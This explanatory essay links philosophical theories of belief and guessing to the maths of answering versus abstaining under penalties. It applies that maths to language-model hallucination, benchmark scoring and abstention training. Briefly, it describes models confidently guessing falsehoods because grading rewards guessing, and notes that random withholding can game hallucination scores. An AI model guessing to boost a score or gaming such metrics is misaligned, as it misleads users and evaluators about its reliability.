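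Dorst and Mandelkern are more lenient than Holguín about ties, and allow people to guess that a fair coin will land heads. If belief follows their rule, someone could pick ticket 512 as the winner of a fair 1,000-ticket lottery and rationally believe that the other 999 will lose. That belief is consistent, but it's hard to see why it would be sensible.

The formula is also difficult to test, because every guess that doesn't skip a more probable answer is best at some value of J, and nobody can observe J directly. Dorst and Mandelkern do add one prediction, that people avoid guesses that include one answer but leave out another with a similar probability. If Yale and Harvard have 40% each and Stanford and NYU 10% each, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" sounds bizarre, since NYU is just as likely as Stanford. "Yale or Harvard" stands out much more clearly, because at its most favorable value of J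 it is worth a third more than any other guess.

### Judging confidence by the guesses it allows

One can also use guesses to evaluate confidence, as Horowitz does. Confidence can't be true or false, but she proposes that it is accurate to the extent that it allows true guesses rather than false ones. She considers only forced choices between two claims, in which one should pick the claim one is more confident of. Choices between two truths or two falsehoods don't count, because everyone would do equally well on them.

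Suppose it is raining, and Susan is 80% confident of this while Matthew is 60% confident. If they have to choose between "it's raining" and "it isn't", both guess correctly, so their answers don't show that Susan's confidence is more accurate. But suppose the choice is between "it's raining" and "this coin will land heads", and they know the coin has a 70% chance of heads. Susan picks rain and is right however the coin lands, while Matthew picks heads and is wrong if it lands tails.

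Horowitz takes this argument from Gabrielle Kerbel, who proved that Susan does better on average over coins of every possible weighting. If the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Susan guesses wrongly 2% of the time and Matthew 8%. Each figure is half the person's Brier score, which is (1 − 0.8)² for Susan and (1 − 0.6)² for Matthew. So with enough questions of the right kind, counting wrong guesses is equivalent to measuring squared error.

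The coins are essential for exposing bad calibration. Horowitz imagines a very lucky man who is more confident of every truth than of every falsehood, though he is far from certain of many truths. He never picks a falsehood when a truth is on offer, so by this test he does as well as someone who knows everything. His confidence could still be very badly calibrated, even though he discriminates perfectly between truths and falsehoods. Coins with known odds expose bad calibration only in people who match their confidence to those odds, which he doesn't do. Horowitz accepts that her theory can't show, for everyone, that being more confident of a truth is more accurate.

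She does not commit to the view that guessing is believing, but her examples show that a single guess reveals little about a person's confidence. "It's raining" is the right guess for both Susan and Matthew, even though their confidence differs.

### Does "I think" report a belief?

Much of the case for weak belief depends on reading "I think" sentences as reports of what the speaker believes. Jennifer Nagel and Timothy Williamson suggest that "I think Varga directed it" is usually just a hedged way of saying that Varga directed it. If so, people's willingness to say it when they are 40% confident shows how they soften claims and may show nothing about belief.

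Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, agree that "I think" can work as a hedge. They explain this by what the phrase reports, since someone who says only that she thinks something implies that she isn't in a position to say it outright. They also point to talk about other people, where hedging is a less likely explanation. A teacher going over a hard multiple-choice exam can ask a student, "What made you think the answer was (c)?", but it would be presumptuous to ask, "What made you sure it was (c)?" This is a good reply to the hedging objection because the teacher already knows the answer and isn't softening a claim about it.

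Sarah Moss instead holds that people speak loosely when they say that someone unsure whether it will rain thinks it will, much as they do when they call a road with slight bends straight. Goodman and Holguín don't try to refute this directly, but loose talk usually stays fairly close to the truth, and a confidence of 48% isn't close to certainty. Holguín adds that what counts as close enough would have to vary between claims as well as between conversations.

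The claim that "think" changes meaning with the question has its own difficulty. Nobody would say, "I think Bond is in London rather than Berlin, but I also think he's in Germany rather than the United Kingdom." If the meaning shifted between the two halves, listeners should be able to hear the sentence as true. Holguín replies that other words shift without people noticing. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, even though Ann is able to learn Finnish and English is the only language she speaks now. This example shows that such shifts are possible, but not that "think" shifts in this way. He argues more persuasively that every theory has to explain why "London" and "Germany" are both good answers when people hear each question on its own.

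Even defenders of the view that beliefs are best guesses, such as Goodman and Holguín, hold that a person must also adopt a guess as her answer to believe it. They accept that a student who runs out of time and ticks (c) at random has guessed (c) without believing it is correct. They also accept that a tennis fan can give Novak Djokovic a 40% chance of winning Wimbledon, and nobody else more than 10%, and still deny that she thinks he will win.

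It is unclear what adopting an answer amounts to. Holguín considers two people who assign the same odds in a race, though only one of them thinks that A will win. He says they would accept the same bets, assert the same things about the race and reason from the same premises. The only relevant difference in their behaviour is what they would say they think. He insists that they say different things because they think different things. But if a belief has no other effect, a critic could reasonably ask whether it is anything more than a willingness to say "I think A will win". This seems to be the most serious problem for the view, and comparing more sentences is unlikely to solve it.

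### Thinking and being sure

If thinking something doesn't play the role that philosophers expect of belief, another state must. Goodman and Holguín say that this state is being sure, in the everyday sense in which people are sure of their own names and birthplaces, even though some extraordinary discovery could change their minds.

Being sure matters for assertion. "It's raining, but I'm not sure it is" sounds terrible, and they explain this with a rule that one should assert only what one is sure of. Being sure also matters for when to stop investigating. In an example from Jane Friedman, Inspector Morse wakes up next to a corpse with a knife in his hand and no memory of the night before. If he only thinks he is the murderer, he can investigate who did it in earnest, but if he is sure, any investigation is a sham.

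Thinking that you should do something is enough for deciding to do it. Goodman and Holguín propose that people typically decide by coming to think that they should do something and then intending to do it, with exceptions such as decisions made in a hurry and perhaps throws in rock paper scissors. People rarely wait until they are sure what they should do, and often they can't wait that long.

This doesn't mean that people should act as if everything they think is true. A woman who sees a 30% chance of rain can think it will stay dry and also think she should take an umbrella. She acts on the second thought, which takes account of the 30%. Similarly, someone who thinks a horse will win, even though it has only a 10% chance, should still refuse an even-money bet on it.

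Goodman and Holguín also use the notion of being sure to challenge Williamson's knowledge norm. In their example, Jones once read that the Battle of Hastings was fought in 1066. Years later he says, "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1066." Goodman and Holguín argue that he still knows the date, because he remembers it, but that he shouldn't state it flatly and could sensibly look it up. So, on their view, a person can know something and still not be in a position to assert it properly. The example won't convince those who think Jones lost his knowledge along with his confidence. Goodman and Holguín still give knowledge a role, since they hold that one should be sure only of what one knows.

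They see no need for a "full belief" that is stronger than thinking and weaker than being sure. Someone who is very confident of rain, but not sure, can still reasonably check the forecast, and she shouldn't say flatly that it will rain. They suggest that philosophers who write about full belief have been writing about being sure, which would make some disagreements about belief partly verbal. The two travellers are equally confident, but Anna, who planned her journey around platform 4, might be sure it is the right platform, while Ben only thinks it is.

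On this view, there is no distinction between guessing and believing, but there is still an important one between thinking something and being sure of it. A confidence threshold doesn't capture that distinction either. Someone who keeps flipping a coin to find out whether it has two heads may eventually become sure that it does, though her confidence never quite reaches 1. Goodman and Holguín also hold that even the highest confidence doesn't guarantee being sure, because a person can have it without having formed an opinion at all.

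### May one say what one believes?

If these philosophers are right about the word "believe", someone who is 40% confident that Varga directed the film can rationally believe that he did. It doesn't follow that she can assert it. Goodman and Holguín would say she shouldn't, since she isn't sure. They report that Dorst and Mandelkern, who also accept that belief is weak, argue elsewhere that reasonably thinking something is enough to assert it properly.

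She could say "I think Varga directed it", which would be true, and neither pair would object. But on this theory it could also be true if she were only 2% confident, as long as she considered Varga the most likely candidate. The listener therefore learns which name she thinks is most likely, but very little about whether to rely on it.

Dorst and Mandelkern use two threats to show what can affect whether someone voices a guess. If someone will punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should say a number, such as 457, even if you have almost no idea. If they will punch you for any mistake, you should keep quiet, even if you do have an idea. The threats change how much you gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one, but they don't change your best guess. The theory of belief as guessing does not quantify either the gain or the loss.

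## How confident must one be before answering beats "I don't know"?

Someone deciding whether to voice a guess needs to know how much a right answer would gain her and how much a wrong one would cost. Those two amounts are enough to calculate a confidence threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns R, a wrong answer costs W and "I don't know" earns nothing. If her confidence in her best answer is *c*, then answering earns her, on average,

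*c* × R − (1 − *c*) × W

This is more than zero, so answering beats silence, when

*c* > W / (R + W)

Suppose the assistant is 40% confident that Varga directed the film. If a right name earns one point and a wrong name loses one, answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the assistant should say "I don't know". If a wrong name loses only half a point, answering earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average, so it should answer. The confidence threshold for answering is 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

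Only the ratio of W to R matters, so we can set R to 1 and look at how the threshold rises with the cost of an error:

| Cost of a wrong answer (W) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

If saying "I don't know" has a payoff of S instead of zero, the threshold becomes (S + W) / (R + W), which is lower when not answering does harm and higher when it has some value. In the jellybean case where a wrong number gets you punched and a right one gets you nothing, R and S are both 0, so the threshold is W/W = 1.

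The formula also helps with the complaint that one percentage point of confidence can't matter much. With a threshold of *t*, the average gain from answering is (R + W) × (*c* − *t*), which is close to zero when confidence is close to the threshold. If R and W are both 1, someone who is 51% confident gains 0.02 points on average by answering, and someone who is 49% confident loses 0.02. The first should answer and the second shouldn't, but the wrong choice would leave either only 0.02 points worse off on average. A sharp threshold is therefore less strange for answering than for believing, where it was hard to say what changed between 94% and 95%.

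### An exam in which nobody should leave a blank

Exams with negative marking are the most familiar use of this rule. In *Shut Up And Guess*, the blogger Yvain describes university finals with 150 true-or-false questions each. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost half a point, and "don't know" earned nothing. The questions were hard enough that every student would have very low confidence, or no answer at all, on at least a few dozen.

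Here R is 1 and W is 1/2, so the threshold is 1/3. On a true-or-false question, a student's confidence in the likelier answer is always at least 1/2, so everyone should answer every question. Even a blind guess earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points on average, so a student who leaves thirty blanks gives up about 7.5 points, or 5% of the total.

Yvain explained this to about five classmates, most of whom had degrees in hard sciences, and convinced none of them. Some suspected a flaw in the arithmetic. Some said they had no idea of the answers, which the calculation already assumes. Others expected to get well over half of their guesses wrong, but a student who could rely on that should reverse each guess. One worry was that all thirty guesses might be wrong, but the chance of that is about one in a billion.

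An examiner who wants blind guessing to earn nothing on average can use the formula to find the right penalty. On a true-or-false question, the threshold has to be 1/2, so a wrong answer must lose a full point, twice what Yvain's examiners deducted. On a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five, so the penalty should be a quarter of a point. Several readers of the post remembered prep books for the SAT, the American college admission test, that explained its penalty this way. A student who can rule out one of the five options has at least a 1/4 chance of being right, and so gains on average by guessing. But one reader's literature teacher told the class to guess only after ruling out two, because she took the word "penalty" to mean that guessing must lose points.

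Exams can also offer more than one way to answer. Another reader recalled an unpopular chemistry exam on which students marked each answer "high confidence" (5 points if right, −3 if wrong), "low confidence" (3 if right, 0 if wrong) or "I don't know" (1 point regardless). By the same kind of calculation, "low confidence" beats "I don't know" when the probability of being right is above 1/3, and "high confidence" beats "low confidence" when it is above 3/5.

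### Pass marks and the fear of losing points

The calculation assumes that every point is worth the same to the student, but this can be false when there is a pass mark. Yvain's exams required more than 75 points out of 150 to pass. Suppose one student already has 76 points for certain, another has 74, and each has thirty questions left that they could only guess blindly. If they care only about passing, the first should leave the questions blank, because guessing would give her about a 2% chance of failing. The second should guess, because he would then have about a 95% chance of passing and will certainly fail otherwise.

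The formula still holds, because R and W should measure what the student cares about. A student who is safely past the mark gains nothing from another correct answer, so her threshold is 1, while one who will fail without more points loses nothing by a wrong answer, so his is 0. In practice, as Yvain says, students can't work out their score so precisely. A student who is 98% sure of each of 76 answers should expect about 74 points from them, and would do better to guess.

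Yvain attributes the blanks to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. He cites research suggesting that, on a true-or-false test where a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, people with typical loss aversion would need to be about 79% sure before answering, although a 50% threshold would maximise their score. A 79% threshold implies that losing a point feels nearly four times as bad as gaining one feels good. If the same weighting applied to Yvain's exams, it would raise the threshold from 33% to about 65%, which would explain why his classmates left questions blank when they were 50% sure of the answer.

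It is debatable whether this is a mistake. If a student suffers more from a lost point, one could include that suffering in W. But the grade depends on the total, and a point gained on one question makes up for a point lost on another. One reader suggested presenting the scoring differently, so that students start with some points, gain half a point for a correct answer, lose half for "don't know" and lose one for an error. If they started with 75 points, every set of answers would get the same total as before. Yet students might well leave fewer blanks, since a blank would now look like a loss too. If their preference changes with the wording, it seems a poor guide to what they should do.

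One of Yvain's friends, whom he calls Larry, eventually accepted the arithmetic but still refused to guess. He said a test should measure knowledge rather than luck, and he wanted his score to show what he didn't know. On a later exam with eight options per question and no penalty, Larry guessed. Yvain takes this as evidence that Larry's principle was a rationalisation, and it may have been. Larry had a point about what exams are for, but it is a criticism of the examiners, who set too small a penalty to discourage guessing.

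Attitudes to risk also raise a question of fairness, because two students with the same knowledge can get different marks if one is more willing to guess. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) used data from the Turkish university entrance exam, which had negative marking, to estimate that women and high-ability students were significantly more averse to risk, which lowers their expected scores. However, the effect on scores was small, while negative marking reduced guessing and made the results considerably more accurate. They conclude that the case for negative marking survives. A small effect is plausible because the answers that cautious students withhold tend to be those near the threshold, which gain little on average. The effect might not be small in an exam like Yvain's, where a student who leaves a blank gives up a quarter of a point on average even when they know nothing.

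### What a true belief is worth

Philosophers reached the same formula by asking what makes it rational to believe something. William James wrote in 1897 that people who want knowledge have two aims, to gain truth and to avoid error. Piller, in *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, calls this James's insight. The aims conflict, since someone could gain every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing. Anyone deciding what to believe therefore has to settle how much avoiding an error matters compared with gaining a truth.

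Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, puts numbers on the two aims. A true belief has a positive value T, a false belief has a negative value F, and having no belief is worth 0. A rational person believes whatever increases the expected total, which means believing a claim when her confidence in it is above

−F / (T − F)

This is the exam formula with T in place of R and −F in place of W. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, the threshold is 2/3. Kenny Easwaran proved the result first, as Dorst acknowledges, but Easwaran wants to explain confidence in terms of belief, while Dorst wants to explain belief in terms of confidence.

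The Lockean thesis lacked a reason for setting its threshold at a particular level, and this result provides one. It also supports Kyburg and Foley's decision to give up the conjunction rule. Each belief is a separate bet, and a person can accept two bets while refusing the riskier bet that both will pay off.

Dorst uses a fair coin to argue that the confidence threshold for belief should normally be above 1/2. A false belief must be worse than a true belief is good, or it would be rational to believe both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails. The argument is reasonable, but it infers these values from a judgement about which beliefs are rational, so it can't justify that judgement.

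The value of being right and the penalty for being wrong can vary between claims, and between conversations about the same claim. Dorst uses this to explain why people say they think unlikely things. Suppose Steve is in the same position as the woman in Holguín's lottery, with a 48% chance of winning and no serious rival. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth −2, it isn't rational to believe that Steve will win, because 48% is below the threshold of 2/3. But when someone asks "Who do you think will win?", they want a name, and being wrong is less serious. Once the penalty for an error falls from 2 to about 0.92, the threshold drops just below 48%, and "I think Steve will win" becomes a reasonable answer.

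If Steve has only five tickets and 995 people have one each, answering "Steve" beats "I don't know" only if an error is less than 1/199 as bad as a truth is good. Dorst thinks the natural reply in this case is "I have no idea!", unless the questioner makes clear that any guess will do. This seems closer to how people talk than Holguín's view that one can reasonably think a person with a 1% chance will win. It also narrows the gap between the two accounts of belief, because one believes one's best guess when errors matter little.

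An exam can state its penalty for wrong answers, but for beliefs Dorst has to infer T and F from what people are willing to say, and then uses those values to explain why they say it. His theory does rule some things out, since he requires the thresholds for a claim and its denial to add up to more than 1, so that it is never rational to believe both. But within that limit it can fit many patterns of speech after the fact.

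### One rule on three scales

AI researchers proposed the same rule for testing language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest choosing the threshold *t* first and deriving the penalty from it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If we set R to 1 and W to *t*/(1 − *t*) in the exam formula, we get *t* back. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, apparently by mistake. The right penalty is 3, and a penalty of 2 gives 2/3.)

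The same threshold can appear in scoring schemes that look quite different. Here are three:

| Scheme | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | With *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full point, scaled penalty | 1 | 0 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | 1, 0, −3 |
| Smaller reward and penalty | 1 − *t* | 0 | −*t* | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |
| Partial credit for abstaining | 1 | *t* | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |

Multiplying every score in the first row by 1 − *t* gives the second row, and adding *t* to every score in the second row gives the third. Neither step changes which option is best, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. So an exam with no penalty for errors can still discourage guessing if it gives enough credit for a blank.

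With *t* at 0.75, the system that answered 120 of 200 film questions and got 90 right scores 90 − 3 × 30 = 0 points under the first scheme. It also scores 0 under the second, and 90 + 0.75 × 80 = 150 under the third. A system that responded "I don't know" to all 200 questions would get the same three scores, because 75% of the first system's answers were right. A system scores higher than it would by always responding "I don't know" only when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above *t*.

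The schemes are no longer interchangeable when scores are averaged over several thresholds. In the first scheme, one wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points, which can outweigh all the points a system earned at lower thresholds. In the second, no answer can gain or lose more than one point. People may also react differently to the schemes, as the suggestion about Yvain's exam implies, even when the schemes reward the same behaviour.

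### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues use the rule to explain why language models so often state falsehoods with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Some of these errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it rarely or never saw. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual tests discourage this.

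Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". W is therefore 0, and so is the threshold, which means any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that has no idea of someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it says "September 10". On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance, so a model that knows half the answers scores 50% if it abstains on the rest and about 62.5% if it guesses.

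Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, covering subjects such as graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing false statements. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination wouldn't change much, because a model that abstained when unsure would still score worse on all the others.

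OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows what accuracy alone leaves out.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

With no penalty, o4-mini wins by 24 to 22. With a penalty of W per error, the scores are 24 − 75W and 22 − 26W, which are equal when W is 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini falls behind once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a correct one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.04. The percentages are rounded, so the exact figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but there are probably few uses in which errors matter so little.

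gpt-5-thinking-mini does worse at higher thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, where an error loses one point, it scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, so a program that always said "I don't know" would beat both. Only 46% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were right. These calculations keep each model's answers fixed, but a model that took account of a stated penalty might have abstained more often.

The example supports the claim that accuracy is a misleading way to rank models, but it doesn't show that accuracy-based grading made o4-mini guess. OpenAI says evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly, by influencing developers, who want their models to do well on the main scoreboards. That is plausible, but the preprint proves only that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading. It doesn't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to score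 well, and a model could also guess because it can't identify which of its answers are doubtful.

### Putting the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks state the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors in the instructions for each question. For instance, a model could be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that have deducted marks for errors and clearly stated the scoring in the instructions, including the JEE, India's engineering entrance exam.

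Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty is unstated, a developer has to guess how cautious to make a model, and no single level of caution is best under every penalty. A model that is told the penalty can be more cautious when it is higher. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes this aim as "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a target that can change with the context. An examiner can check for this by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking it for a confidence figure. Only experiments can show whether models actually follow instructions about when to answer.

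Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it does. They consider this impractical for a benchmark, since the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept stated thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, because a model that responds correctly to any threshold will also respond correctly to a well-chosen one. This seems right for testing, but a developer releasing a product still has to choose a suitable threshold.

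### Every threshold sets a price on error

A developer who picks a confidence threshold is judging the stakes, even if the threshold is just a round number. Choosing a threshold of *t* amounts to treating an error as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a correct answer is good. A developer who chooses 80% because it "feels about right" has decided, perhaps without noticing, that an error is four times as bad as a correct answer is good. Answering every question amounts to treating errors as harmless, and answering only when certain amounts to giving correct answers no weight against any risk of error.

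Once someone has set the stakes, though, the threshold follows from them. If an error loses three times as many points as a correct answer gains, a threshold of 0.6 allows some answers that lose points on average, and a threshold of 0.9 withholds some that would gain points. This holds only if the confidence figures are calibrated.

So there can be a principled threshold for answering even if no level of confidence separates guesses from beliefs. For the film, where the assistant is 40% confident, a plain "Varga" beats "I don't know" if the harm from a wrong name is less than two-thirds of the benefit from the right one. That is probably true at a pub quiz but not for a printed festival programme, and the assistant can't tell from its confidence which of the two the user has in mind.

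## How much correct information does a confidence threshold discard?

When the assistant is 40% confident in "Varga" and says "I don't know", there is a 60% chance that it has withheld a wrong name and a 40% chance that it has withheld the right one. A threshold withholds every answer that falls below it, so the discarded correct answers can add up.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, 20 at each of five confidence levels: 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It gets 19, 16, 12, 8 and 4 right at those levels, or 59 in all.

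| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 47 | 13 | 78% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 69% | 4 |
| None | 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 0 |

A threshold of 0.9 prevents 40 of the 41 errors, but it also withholds 40 of the 59 correct answers. Lowering it to 0.7 is worthwhile for most purposes, since this releases 16 more correct answers and only 4 more wrong ones. Each further reduction releases fewer correct answers for each wrong one, and the last, from 0.3 to no threshold, releases 4 correct answers and 16 wrong ones.

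With a calibrated model, the accuracy of the released answers is higher than the threshold, because the threshold is the minimum confidence required for each answer and accuracy is an average over all of them. Someone who wants three in four answers to be right might confuse the two and set the threshold at 0.75. That withholds 24 correct answers, while a threshold of 0.5 already gives 78% accuracy and withholds 12 correct answers.

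### What lifts the curve

If we plot accuracy on answered questions against coverage, the rows of the table form a curve that falls from 95% accuracy at 20% coverage to 59% at full coverage. Changing the threshold moves the model along this curve but doesn't shift the curve itself. Better calibration doesn't shift it either, because it changes the confidence figures without changing how they rank the answers.

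The shape of the curve depends on discrimination. If the model gave every answer the same confidence, withholding some would be no better than withholding at random, and the curve would be flat at 59%. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, accuracy would stay at 100% until the model had given all 59 correct answers, and then fall. The model in the table is in between, with an AUROC of about 0.81.

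Suppose another model also gets 59 answers right, but is 95% confident in 40 of its answers, and 38 of those are right. If it gives only those 40, it reaches 95% accuracy and withholds 21 correct answers. The model in the table had to withhold 40 correct answers to reach 95% accuracy, and no other threshold would have let it match this result.

A model can also improve by answering more questions correctly. If it got 70 of the 100 questions right, its curve would end at 70% instead of 59%. But for a fixed set of answers, only better discrimination raises the curve.

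### A simulated price for fewer errors

Yona and colleagues simulated the trade-off for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They drew 25,000 confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one skewed high for correct answers and one skewed low for errors. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so any loss had to come from the overlap, not from bad calibration. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

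They call this loss a "utility tax". It is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95 or more. For 1,000 questions, these percentages come to:

| AUROC | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no abstaining | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 390 |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 210 |
| 0.95 | more than 712 | 50 | fewer than 38 |

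At an AUROC of 0.71, the model withholds 390 correct answers to prevent 200 errors, so about two-thirds of the answers it withholds are correct. By the reasoning used to set thresholds, withholding these answers is better than answering everything only if an error does at least 1.95 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This condition is surely met for questions about drug doses but probably not for pub quiz questions.

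The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all 1,000 questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Of the 410 answers it does give, 50 are wrong, or about 12%. With the same two distributions, getting errors down to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding roughly 97% of the valid answers. That figure deserves little weight because it depends on the exact shape of the invented distributions at very high confidence. But it does show that the loss can depend heavily on whether the target error rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

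These losses come from a simulation, so they matter only if real models distinguish correct from incorrect answers about as poorly as the simulated one. Yona and colleagues collected AUROCs from earlier studies and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one study, semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and in a third, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

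These are old models, and Meyer and colleagues found much higher AUROCs for stated confidence, though in a very small test. The AUROC is also only a summary, so two models with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of correct answers at the same error target. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve.

### Can models learn to spot their own errors?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that poor discrimination is very hard to fix, because models may lack the information needed to distinguish all their errors from their correct answers. They point out that models make some errors with high internal confidence, and that training got models to confess to deliberate violations but not to report false statements. This is partly why they would rather have models express doubt than withhold answers.

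Yona and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that the information is in the model and researchers haven't yet found a good way to read it. Researchers already train probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal states as input and predict whether its answer is right. If models do represent truth internally, better probes might raise the AUROC enough to make the loss negligible. Yona and colleagues doubt this, partly because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions. They think it would require a single representation of truth that covers even very obscure facts. That requirement seems too strict, because a probe that worked for half of the obscure facts would still save many correct answers.

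Some evidence shows that training can improve discrimination. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. One version of a small Qwen model, trained to imitate examples of such decisions, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems. That was almost exactly the share it could solve (81.8%), but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. It had learned how often to pass problems on but not which ones, and it would have done slightly better by always choosing to solve.

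Yang and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each right decision and penalizing each wrong one. This raised the share of right decisions to 87.8% without making the model worse at mathematics. Training the whole model this way also worked better than adding a separate probe or adapter.

This gives some support to the view that discrimination can improve, but the gains were smaller on science questions, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. It may also be easier to distinguish hard equations from easy ones than to determine whether "Varga" was recalled or made up. It is therefore unclear how far training or probes can reduce the loss of correct information about obscure facts, where false statements are most common.

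### How scores price "I don't know"

Whether a developer notices the withheld answers depends on how the model is scored. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that any single score over all questions has to value an abstention relative to a right and a wrong answer. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as an error. A hallucination rate, if defined as the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts it the same as a correct answer. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy puts an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer.

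The formula for answering under penalties gives very different thresholds for these scores. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The table shows how both models do on each score, and the threshold a model should use to do best on that score.

| Score | Best threshold | Answers 5% of questions | Answers 80% of questions |
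|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 1 | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.5 | 4.9 | 64 |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate than the bolder one, but also much lower accuracy. Neither result shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold. The bolder model might also get 99% of its answers right if it gave only the 5% it was most confident in.

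A model can even lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. If the model with 59 right answers and 41 wrong ones withheld a random half of its answers, its hallucination rate would fall from 41% to about 20%. It would lose about 30 correct answers, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered would remain 59%.

Some benchmarks use a compromise called F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy on answered questions. If a model answers *n* of *N* questions and gets *k* right, this works out as

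F1 = 2*k* / (*N* + *n*)

Answering one more question raises F1, on average, if the model's confidence in the answer is more than half its current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.7 should therefore answer whenever it is more than 35% confident. For the calibrated model in the worked example, F1 peaks at 61% with a threshold of 0.3, compared with 59% with no threshold or a threshold of 0.5. Since F1 can't be more than 1, withholding an answer never raises it, on average, if the model is more than 50% confident. The threshold that maximizes F1 is also lower for weak models than for strong ones, which is hard to justify, because the harm from a false statement doesn't depend on how much else the model knows.

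### Comparing methods at equal coverage

To find out which of two models abstains better, one can raise the bolder model's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, and then compare how often they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also split that error rate into parts, to separate better answers from better choices about what to withhold:

error rate = *e*/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

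*e* is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, *c* is coverage, and *D* is the share of withheld questions that the model would have got wrong. *A* is the net number of errors that retraining corrects, divided by the number of answers given. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.5, *e* is 0.41, *c* is 0.6 and *A* is 0, because nobody has retrained the model. The model withholds 40 answers, 28 of them wrong, so *D* is 0.7. The formula gives 0.683 − 0.467, or about 0.217, which is 13 errors in 60 answers.

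TruthRL trains a model to abstain by giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It was compared with a plain confidence threshold on the original model, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL was wrong on an average of 26.9% of those it answered. The threshold, which used semantic entropy to measure confidence, was wrong on 31.3%.

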